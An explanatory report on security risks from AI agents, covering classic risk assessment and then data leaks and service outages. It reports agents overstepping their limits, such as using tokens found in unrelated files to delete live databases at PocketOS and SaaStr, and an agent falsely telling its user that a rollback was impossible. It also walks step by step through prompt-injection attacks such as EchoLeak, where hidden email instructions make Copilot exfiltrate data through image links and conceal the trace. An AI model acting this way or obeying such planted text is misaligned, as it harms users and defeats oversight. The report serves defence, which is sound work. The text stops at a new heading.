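# Data leaks, service disruption and physical harm from autonomous AI systems, and how these risks are assessed

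## What does classic information-security risk assessment measure, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run software, approve purchases and, in some cases, control machines. That work requires access to private data, networks and accounts with permission to make changes. Even when nobody is attacking it, an agent with such access can disclose data, halt a service or, if it controls equipment, injure someone.

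Organisations have assessed the risks of ordinary computer systems since at least the 1970s. The established method, called classic risk assessment here, rates each threat to a system by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, so that an organisation can deal with the largest risks first. It developed around machine rooms and databases, decades before AI agents were in use.

### Three properties and five terms

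Information security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that data stay secret from people who have no right to them (a stolen customer list violates this). Integrity means that data stay correct (a corrupted account balance violates this), and availability means that data and systems stay reachable when people need them (a crashed booking site violates this). One event can compromise more than one of these properties. If an employee copies secret files onto a system not cleared to hold them, the files lose confidentiality, and the system loses availability while it is offline for staff to clean up.

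That last example comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) supplies most of the vocabulary. An asset is anything the organisation values, from a server to its reputation. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. NIST separates the threat event from its source because many sources can produce the same event. For example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, most often a missing or faulty safeguard. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens and does harm, impact is the size of that harm, and risk is a function of the two.

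### Assessing a customer database

Suppose a retailer keeps the names, addresses and order histories of 50,000 customers in a database on one server. If it follows NIST's risk assessment process, it first decides the assessment's purpose, scope and assumptions. It then carries out the assessment itself, which NIST divides into five tasks. Afterwards it communicates the results and keeps them up to date.

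Assessors start by identifying threat sources and the events they could cause. NIST sorts sources into four families: adversarial, accidental (people's mistakes), structural (failures of equipment or software) and environmental (disasters and failures of outside infrastructure). The retailer's list might include a criminal who wants to sell the records, an administrator who deletes the wrong table, a failing disk and a flood. Assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For the other families, they rate only how widely the effects would spread.

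The second task is to find vulnerabilities and what NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are existing circumstances that raise or lower the odds of harm. In this case, the database software lacks a recent security update, and the backups are in the same room as the server. Predisposing conditions would include a site on a flood plain, which raises the odds of harm, or the lack of a network connection to the server, which lowers the odds of a remote attack.

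The third task is to estimate likelihood, which combines the chance that somebody starts the attack (or that the accident occurs) with the chance that it then does damage. Assessors rate each chance on a five-step scale from very low to very high and look up the combination in a table. The retailer judges that a criminal is highly likely to try and, because the update is missing, highly likely to succeed, so the overall likelihood is high.

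The fourth task is to rate the impact on a similar scale, where "high" covers major financial loss, loss of a primary function, and death or life-threatening injury. Losing all 50,000 records would be a major financial loss, so the retailer also rates the impact "high". The fifth task is to combine the two ratings using a second table, where high likelihood and high impact give a high risk. If the retailer installs the update and the criminal's chance of success falls to low, the overall likelihood and the risk both drop to moderate.

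The tables make risk assessment look more exact than it is. NIST notes that "likelihood" here is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a likelihood in the strict statistical sense. The tables are examples that each organisation may replace. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement", and that any assessment loses its validity as systems and threats change.

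The other widely known standard is ISO/IEC 27005, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the current edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the calculation is part of a longer management process. An organisation sets its risk criteria, including how much risk it will accept, and assigns each risk an owner, a person or body with the authority to manage it and the duty to answer for it. The organisation then treats the risk by giving up the activity, removing the source, reducing the likelihood or consequences, sharing the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keeping it. The owner has to accept the residual risk that remains after treatment. The organisation reviews its risks on two cycles, a slow strategic one for changes in its overall situation and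 a faster operational one for individual scenarios.

The 2022 edition also describes two ways of finding risks. The asset-based approach starts from particular assets, their weaknesses and the threats to them. The event-based approach, as the certification body PECB describes it in *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, starts at a higher level, with risk sources and the strategic scenarios in which they affect interested parties. NIST warns that the starting point of an analysis can bias it and hide some risks, and recommends a second analysis from a different starting point.

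### Putting a price on the risk

Where an organisation can estimate money and frequencies, it can replace "high" and "moderate" with a yearly cost. The formula, which students meet in textbooks such as *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, is:

annual loss expectancy = loss per event × events per year

As early as 1974, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) included a section on annual loss expectancy in its *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*. Five years later, the National Bureau of Standards (1979) made yearly loss figures the basis for choosing cost-effective safeguards for a computing facility.

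For the retailer's database, with invented figures, the sums might look like this:

| Event | Property lost | Loss per event | Events per year | Annual loss expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies the customer records | Confidentiality | $200,000 | 0.2 (one in five years) | $40,000 |
| A faulty import corrupts orders | Integrity | $15,000 | 1 | $15,000 |
| The server goes down for an afternoon | Availability | $5,000 | 4 | $20,000 |

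The figure is useful mainly for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price. If a monitoring service would halve the frequency of theft, the figure in the first row would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 a year, so the service would be worth buying at $12,000 a year but not at $25,000.

The table shows two weaknesses of this method. First, a yearly average hides the size of a single loss. A $4 million theft that happens once a century also averages $40,000 a year, but the retailer might not survive it. NIST similarly notes that several risks that strike together, or one that keeps recurring, can exceed what an organisation can bear even if it could absorb each one alone. Second, the retailer can count past outages, but the 0.2 for theft is a guess about what criminals will do. NIST's own scales give yearly frequencies for accidents ("high" is 10 to 100 times a year) but only verbal grades,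 such as "highly likely", for attacks.

### What an AI agent consists of

Now suppose the retailer connects an agent to the same database to answer customers' questions about orders and issue refunds. The agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is trained on a great deal of text and produces new text in response to what it receives. By itself, a model can only produce output. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe the parts that turn a model into an agent: tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows and the privileges to act.

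Tools are functions that the surrounding software makes available, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. One common way to connect them is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), the application that houses the model runs a client, which queries one or more servers for the functions they offer and sends them requests. Data sources are whatever the agent can read, which here means the customer database, the support inbox and perhaps the web. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or conversations. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems and determine what those systems let it do.

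The parts work together in a loop. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the software sends the message to the model, along with the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool and anything relevant from memory. The model returns a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup with the agent's credential and sends the result to the model, which then requests another tool or writes a reply to the customer. The model chooses each step while the program is running, whereas in a conventional refund program a programmer fixed the sequence in advance. The retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the database result all reach the model as text. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

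Autonomy is a matter of degree. At the low end, a person states each task exactly and approves each action before it takes effect. At higher levels, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents receive underspecified goals, make long-term plans, work without continuous human intervention and sometimes create sub-agents for parts of the job. The agencies' example of such a goal, "minimise downtime for this server", leaves nearly everything unspecified, including which actions are off limits. They note that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because updates require a restart.

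Autonomy and access vary separately. An agent that runs unattended all night but can only read a product catalogue has a lot of autonomy and little power to do damage. One that holds an administrator's password but waits for approval at each step has little autonomy and could do serious damage. The agencies' advice is mostly about access. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

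### Four working assumptions

The assumptions below are habits found in the examples, templates and definitions that assessors work from, and neither standard sets them as rules. They have worked well enough for most software.

Assessors usually expect harm to start with an adversary or a defect. The sample lists in NIST's guide contain 84 kinds of attack and 18 events without an attacker, and half of those 18 are fires, floods, storms and an earthquake. Early work on AI had the same emphasis. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, mapped weaknesses across the life of an AI system and examined how malicious actors could exploit each one. Its 23 case studies, some real and some theoretical, all concern cyber-attacks.

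Classic risk assessments also assume that a component does what its programmers wrote. NIST's taxonomy of threat sources classes software failures as structural, caused by ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected operating range. It has a separate category for erroneous actions, which it attributes to people. A program that chooses the wrong action while working normally within its operating range doesn't clearly fit either category. An assessor could stretch one of them to cover this case, but would have to think of it first.

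A third habit is to treat permissions as a description of behaviour. Security teams follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. They then tend to assume, for example, that a billing program with write access to the invoice table will use it to write invoices. But permissions only set an outer limit, and the program stays well inside it because its code is fixed. NIST's sample events include faulty permissions, but only those caused by an administrator's mistake in the settings. Harmful use of a correct permission appears in the lists mainly as the work of a malicious insider.

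Finally, classic assessment assumes that the loss is mainly to information. NIST defines the level of impact as the harm that follows when information is disclosed, altered or destroyed without authority, or when information or a system becomes unavailable. The guide lists injury and loss of life among the possible harms, but treats them as consequences of something going wrong with information. If a warehouse robot strikes a worker while every file stays secret, correct and available, the accident is hard to fit into that definition.

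The standards cover more than hackers and stolen files. Three of NIST's four types of threat source involve no adversary, and the guide allows an organisation to concentrate on non-adversarial threats if those matter more to it. ISO is broader still, because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", allows a human source of risk to be unintentional, and counts the failure of something expected to happen as an event. A careful assessor could record an agent's bad decision under either standard. In practice, though, an assessor who works down the sample lists will spend most of the time on attackers.

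Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners hold that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should manage their risks within existing security frameworks. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that frameworks centred on confidentiality, integrity and availability are no longer sufficient for AI agents. They object to what goes into the assessment but keep the usual way of calculating risk. When they assess four protocols that agents use to communicate, they identify twelve risks and rate them by likelihood and impact, much as a NIST assessor would.

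## How do AI agents leak data?

Anyone can write to the retailer's agent, which has access to 50,000 customer records. A stranger who hides an instruction in a message might therefore get the agent to hand over some of those records. Agents also leak data when nobody is attacking them, for example by copying a private file to a public website because that was the easiest way to finish a task.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

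A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The retailer's software can put different labels before the company's instructions and the customer's message, but the labels are tokens too. A well-trained model will usually follow the company's instructions and treat the customer's message as information, but nothing in the way it computes its output enforces that difference.

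Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types commands in SQL, the language that many databases use, into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, the model may do so, because the CV and the recruiter's request reach it as one text.

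David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the old "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so anyone building a system around one should expect an attacker to sometimes control what it does.

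### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack, also called EchoLeak, through each of Microsoft's defences.

The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions doesn't recognise them. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the model receives the attacker's instructions in the same sequence of tokens as the company's internal documents.

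Following the instructions in the email, the model selects sensitive details from the documents. Copilot can't send email on its own, so the attack uses an image to get the data out. To display an image from the web, a program sends a request to the image's address, and the request includes any text in that address. The model writes the stolen details into an image address and puts the image in its answer.

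The attack also bypassed two other defences. Microsoft's software removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in one particular way. The chat window blocked images from sites outside an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites, so the attack sent the image request through Teams. When the answer appeared, the window loaded the image automatically, and Teams passed the request and the data on to the attacker's server. The employee would have noticed at most a broken image, because the email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

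Copilot had permission to read the employee's documents, and Teams had permission to fetch web content. The attacker only influenced how they used those permissions, so an assessor who checked the access settings would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, class EchoLeak as a demonstrated attack because nobody has documented harm to a customer. They also point out that the usual description, "zero-click", means only that the victim didn't have to click on anything malicious. The attack still depended on the employee using Copilot.

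Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database agreed on the facts of the flaw but rated its severity differently. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale (critical), while the database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against OpenAI's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers could have missed the theft. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

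### Three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak depended on a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Copilot met all three conditions because it could read internal files, it took in emails from strangers, and its answers could trigger requests to other servers.

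The retailer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three conditions. If the agent can read only the public product catalogue, a stranger may mislead it but will learn nothing secret. If it reads only text written by trusted employees, the stranger cannot give it instructions. If nothing the agent produces can leave the company, it may still follow the stranger's instructions and collect the records, but the stranger will not receive them.

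The second condition is hard to remove because outsiders' text ends up in internal systems. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a September 2025 case in which researchers put instructions into a company's form for enquiries from potential customers. The text went into the company's Salesforce database. When an employee later asked Salesforce's agent about the enquiry, the agent read the instructions as part of the company's own records.

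Willison usually recommends blocking an agent's ability to send data out, because this reduces its usefulness least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of its answers in this mode. Removing one condition prevents data theft but leaves other harms possible. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete orders or tell a customer something false.

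Designers also tend to overlook some of the ways out. Several products have relied on lists of approved destinations, and attackers or researchers found a destination on the list that would serve their purpose:

| Product | Approved destination | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Teams service | It fetched content from other sites |
| Salesforce's agent | A domain that had once been trusted | Its registration had expired, and researchers bought it |
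| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own interface for developers | An attacker could collect files there with an account of their own |

In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that an AI agent can leak data through its choice of which permitted links to open. Claude's web tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it or a page that Claude had already opened linked to it. Paul built a site with many links and got Claude to open them in an order that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

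A company that sells an agent can close such gaps in its own product, but it has less control once customers add tools themselves, which the Model Context Protocol makes easy. One tool may read private files, a second may browse the web and a third may send messages, each of them harmless alone. Willison also cites a server for GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

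### Leaks without an attacker

The clearest documented case also comes from GitHub. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had made public more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Glow's *PixelLeak* (2026) lists a leading AI laboratory and one of the world's largest technology companies among those affected.

AI agents can leak data while carrying out a reasonable request. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how developers asked agents to change software and attach screenshots of the result so that colleagues could review the change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a proposed change but had no way to attach a picture. A person would have opened a browser and dragged the file in. The agents could only type commands, so they created new public repositories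 (GitHub's term for project folders), put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private discussion. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records or an internal payments console.

When Glow reproduced the problem in its laboratory, the agent gave the same explanation in its recorded reasoning, that the images had to be somewhere reviewers could see them. The agent had the developer's permission to create public repositories and used it for a purpose the developer hadn't considered. Classic risk assessment tends to overlook this gap between permissions and behaviour.

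Ordinary monitoring didn't catch the leak. Heaton reports that 93% of the cases were under employees' personal usernames, whereas companies usually check only their official accounts. In addition, tools that search code for stray passwords scan only text, not images. Glow, which sells security products, made the count itself. It counted images that anyone could have viewed, which gives little indication of how many people did. Even so, the mechanism is well established because Glow could reproduce it.

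Secrets can also leak because an agent reads more than it needs. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead collected all of the computer's environment variables, where many programs keep their passwords, and exposed passwords that were still in use. A password that an agent has read becomes part of the model's input, and may then end up in a log, a saved conversation or code that the model writes. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, list logging and unintended tool output among the ways personal data can leak.

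An agent can also leak data through its memory. A conventional program would look up notes from earlier conversations with a fixed query, such as "all notes for customer 4,711". Agents often search by similarity of meaning instead, as Kim and colleagues explain. Suppose the retailer's agent has noted that one customer's parcel went to a women's refuge, and another customer later asks about a delivery to the same street. The search may return the first customer's note because it is relevant to the question. Unless the software also checks whose note it is, the agent could reveal the first customer's whereabouts to the second.

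An agent can also leak data when it has broader access than the person using it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see every meeting in an organisation, when it should see only those that the person asking is allowed to see. An employee who innocently asks why a manager is busy on Thursday might learn about planned redundancies. The employee could not have looked this up directly, but the database checks only the bot's credential. Checking the employee's permissions at every lookup would prevent this, but the agencies warn that some systems check permissions only once, when the agent starts.

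These cases matter for the choice of defences because a filter that looks for malicious instructions has nothing to detect when no adversary is involved. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures of various kinds without an adversary.

### Training and filters

Developers reduce prompt injection partly by training models to prioritize instructions from the user and the operator. They may also mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder but not impossible. Filters provide further protection. Anthropic's products, for example, use what the company calls probes to check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In "auto mode", a setting that lets an agent work without asking for approval at each step, another classifier checks the model's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones.

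Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how well these measures work. The table below shows how often attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September 2026. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Task and type of attack | Attempts allowed | Success without injection filters | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
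| Mixed tasks, fixed set of known attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Mixed tasks, fixed set of known attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, strong adaptive attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
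| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

The first two rows come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked against many models. Anthropic's Claude models did best. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the rest. The test conditions differed somewhat because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection filters and the other models through their public interfaces, which may have had filters.

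A fixed set of attacks shows only how a model handles attacks of that kind. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later used for testing. An earlier version of that attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and the stronger version succeeded about six times as often against the same model. A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has tried a better attack yet.

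Anthropic considers the coding test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts may give them away. That argument is fair for a company's private agent but less reassuring for a widely sold product, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private. For example, Aim Security's researchers had a working demonstration against Copilot before they reported anything to Microsoft.

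The coding results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. All of the stronger attacker's successes came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have given the wrong picture of the product. The results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the classifier determined which requests reached it.

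An attack's success depends on the number of attempts as well as the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlled a computer's screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios, because 200 independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would almost certainly have produced at least one success. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

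Anthropic notes that an attacker could also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the benchmark's 0.1% rate held for real inboxes, about one agent in that thousand would follow the email's instructions. For this reason, Willison dismisses products that advertise a 95% detection rate, and has said that even 99% is a failing grade in security, where attackers look for the remaining 1%.

The best result so far comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install.

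People asked to approve each action often approve dangerous ones that these filters would block. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and replaced the command in one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

### Protection by design

David C, the NCSC director, expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. Training, filters and labels are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't make. He therefore advises developers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that applies the same rules whatever the model produces. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable.

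One way to build such safeguards is to track where each piece of data came from and restrict where it may go. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on this approach, in 2025. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts values, such as a date or a name, from untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. It records each value's source and who may see it, and checks that record before every action.

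Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent built this way to read a supplier's latest email and confirm the delivery date. The plan is to open the email, extract the date and send a reply. If the email also contains an instruction to attach the customer list, it might affect the second model's output, but that model can only return a value where the plan expects a date. The plan has no step that opens the customer list, and even if it did, the software would block customer records from being sent to a supplier. The supplier could still give a false date, because the system controls where information goes but can't check whether it is true.

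This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. The first model has to write its plan without reading the email, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever the supplier asks". Much of an agent's appeal is that it can change its plan when it learns something new, which a fixed plan limits. In a second 2025 paper, led by Beurer-Kellner, some of the same researchers set out different designs for different situations.

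A simpler rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. Once the retailer's agent has read a stranger's email, it can do only what the stranger could. That would have stopped EchoLeak, since a stranger has no right to open internal files. It would also stop an assistant that has read a client's email from checking the employee's calendar to suggest a meeting, which is the sort of task people buy assistants for.

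Microsoft and OpenAI have offered stricter protection as an option. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included ways to exclude outside emails from some of Copilot's answers, which could make Copilot miss relevant information. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and limits some of what ChatGPT can do. Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

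Some at Anthropic are more optimistic about filters. Cat Wu, who works on its coding agent, said in 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The company's measurements support that for web browsing in auto mode, but not for coding, where the stronger attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios with the injection probes switched on. For an agent that can read customer records, the evidence favours the NCSC's advice to first restrict what the agent can do, then use filters to reduce the remaining risk.

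Restrictions on data flow also help when there is no attacker. A rule that nothing from a private repository may go to a public one would have kept the screenshots from leaking, whatever the agent's reason for publishing them. But somebody has to decide which data are private and keep the rules up to date, and the rule would also block a developer who wanted to make private code public.

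## How can an AI agent halt a service that nobody is attacking?

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect their cars and rental staff had no record of them. Nobody had attacked PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task and had access to a credential that could delete live data.

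### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the following day. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

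The agent needed a credential to do that, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other operations, including deletion. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

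When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model composes such explanations afterwards and may only be producing a plausible story. But the explanation fits a known pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one, and an internal incident in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching files for other tokens.

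### How much data PocketOS got back

Crane and Railway agree about the request that deleted the volume, but disagree about what protections were in place. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Three days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this token had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

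Crane believed the backups were gone, as Railway's documentation said they would be. But Abdelwahab says the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer.

Some accounts still describe a permanent loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss". The best source on the outcome is *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report written after the recovery with statements from both sides. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their getting in touch on Sunday. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got back all its data, and Crane's public statements give no reason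 to doubt it.

PocketOS had little reason to expect this. Eleven days before the incident, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request and asked whether Railway had its own copy. On Railway's support forum, an employee replied in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Recovery time and recovery point

Business continuity is an organisation's ability to keep its essential work going through a disruption. Planners set two limits for each system in advance, both defined in the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery point objective is how old the newest recoverable data may be when the system fails.

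For example, if the retailer takes 200 orders a day and makes a backup every midnight, a failure at noon loses about 100 orders and one just before midnight loses nearly 200. If the latest backup were three months old, the retailer would lose about 18,000.

PocketOS was running again on the old backup within about 30 hours of the deletion, but with three months of data missing. Its recovery time with the data intact was about two days. News reports often give the outage as 30 hours, which is roughly how much time had passed when Crane published the post, still without knowing whether Railway could recover the data. The recovery point was three months before the deletion until Sunday's restoration moved it close to the moment of the deletion.

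The restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS spent most of the two days without access to anyone who knew that recovery was possible and could carry it out. Meanwhile, Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. An assessor who priced this event as a few hours of downtime, like the $5,000 afternoon in the retailer's table, would have missed most of the cost.

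### What would have prevented it

Several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the deletion or limited the damage. Railway already had most of them in some form.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | Situation in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token in a file | Short-lived logins that leave no token on disk | Railway offered these for connecting agents |
| The token worked for live data | A token limited to the test environment | Railway offered one, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account |
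| A test task reached live storage | Separate accounts and credentials for test and live systems | The token gave access to both |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can undo a deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none for direct requests |
| The customer's backups disappeared too | Backups that the customer's credentials can't delete | Railway had copies elsewhere, but Crane didn't know |

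PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. Crane therefore wants tokens to be limited by operation as well, so that one made for managing domains can change only domains.

Unlike the other safeguards, delayed deletion and separate backups work whatever the reason for the deletion, so nobody has to foresee that an agent will go looking for tokens. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to backups. The delay wouldn't have kept PocketOS online, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have reversed it almost immediately. It would help less if a company didn't notice missing records until the following week.

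Other organisations have recovered less from their backups. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026. The developer recovered only part of the data.

### Why a written instruction is not an access control

PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent written safety rules. Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had also relied on written instructions while using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, the agent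 had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

A written instruction can influence only the model, because the database never receives it. An access control takes effect in the database, which runs a command only if the credential sent with it allows that command. If Replit's agent had held a read-only credential, the database would have rejected the deletion even if the model had ignored every warning.

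An agent also has to interpret its instructions. One of the rules that PocketOS's agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A sensible reader would extend that rule to deleting a database, but its wording doesn't cover that. A broader ban on deleting live data might not have prevented the deletion if the agent mistook the live volume for a test volume. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their agents, are "advisory, not enforcing."

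SaaStr considers the shared database the biggest problem in its case. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the test version of the app used the same data as the live one, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit now provides separate test and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, still reach the live database when the developer publishes a new version. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for the developer's approval before applying them.

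### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

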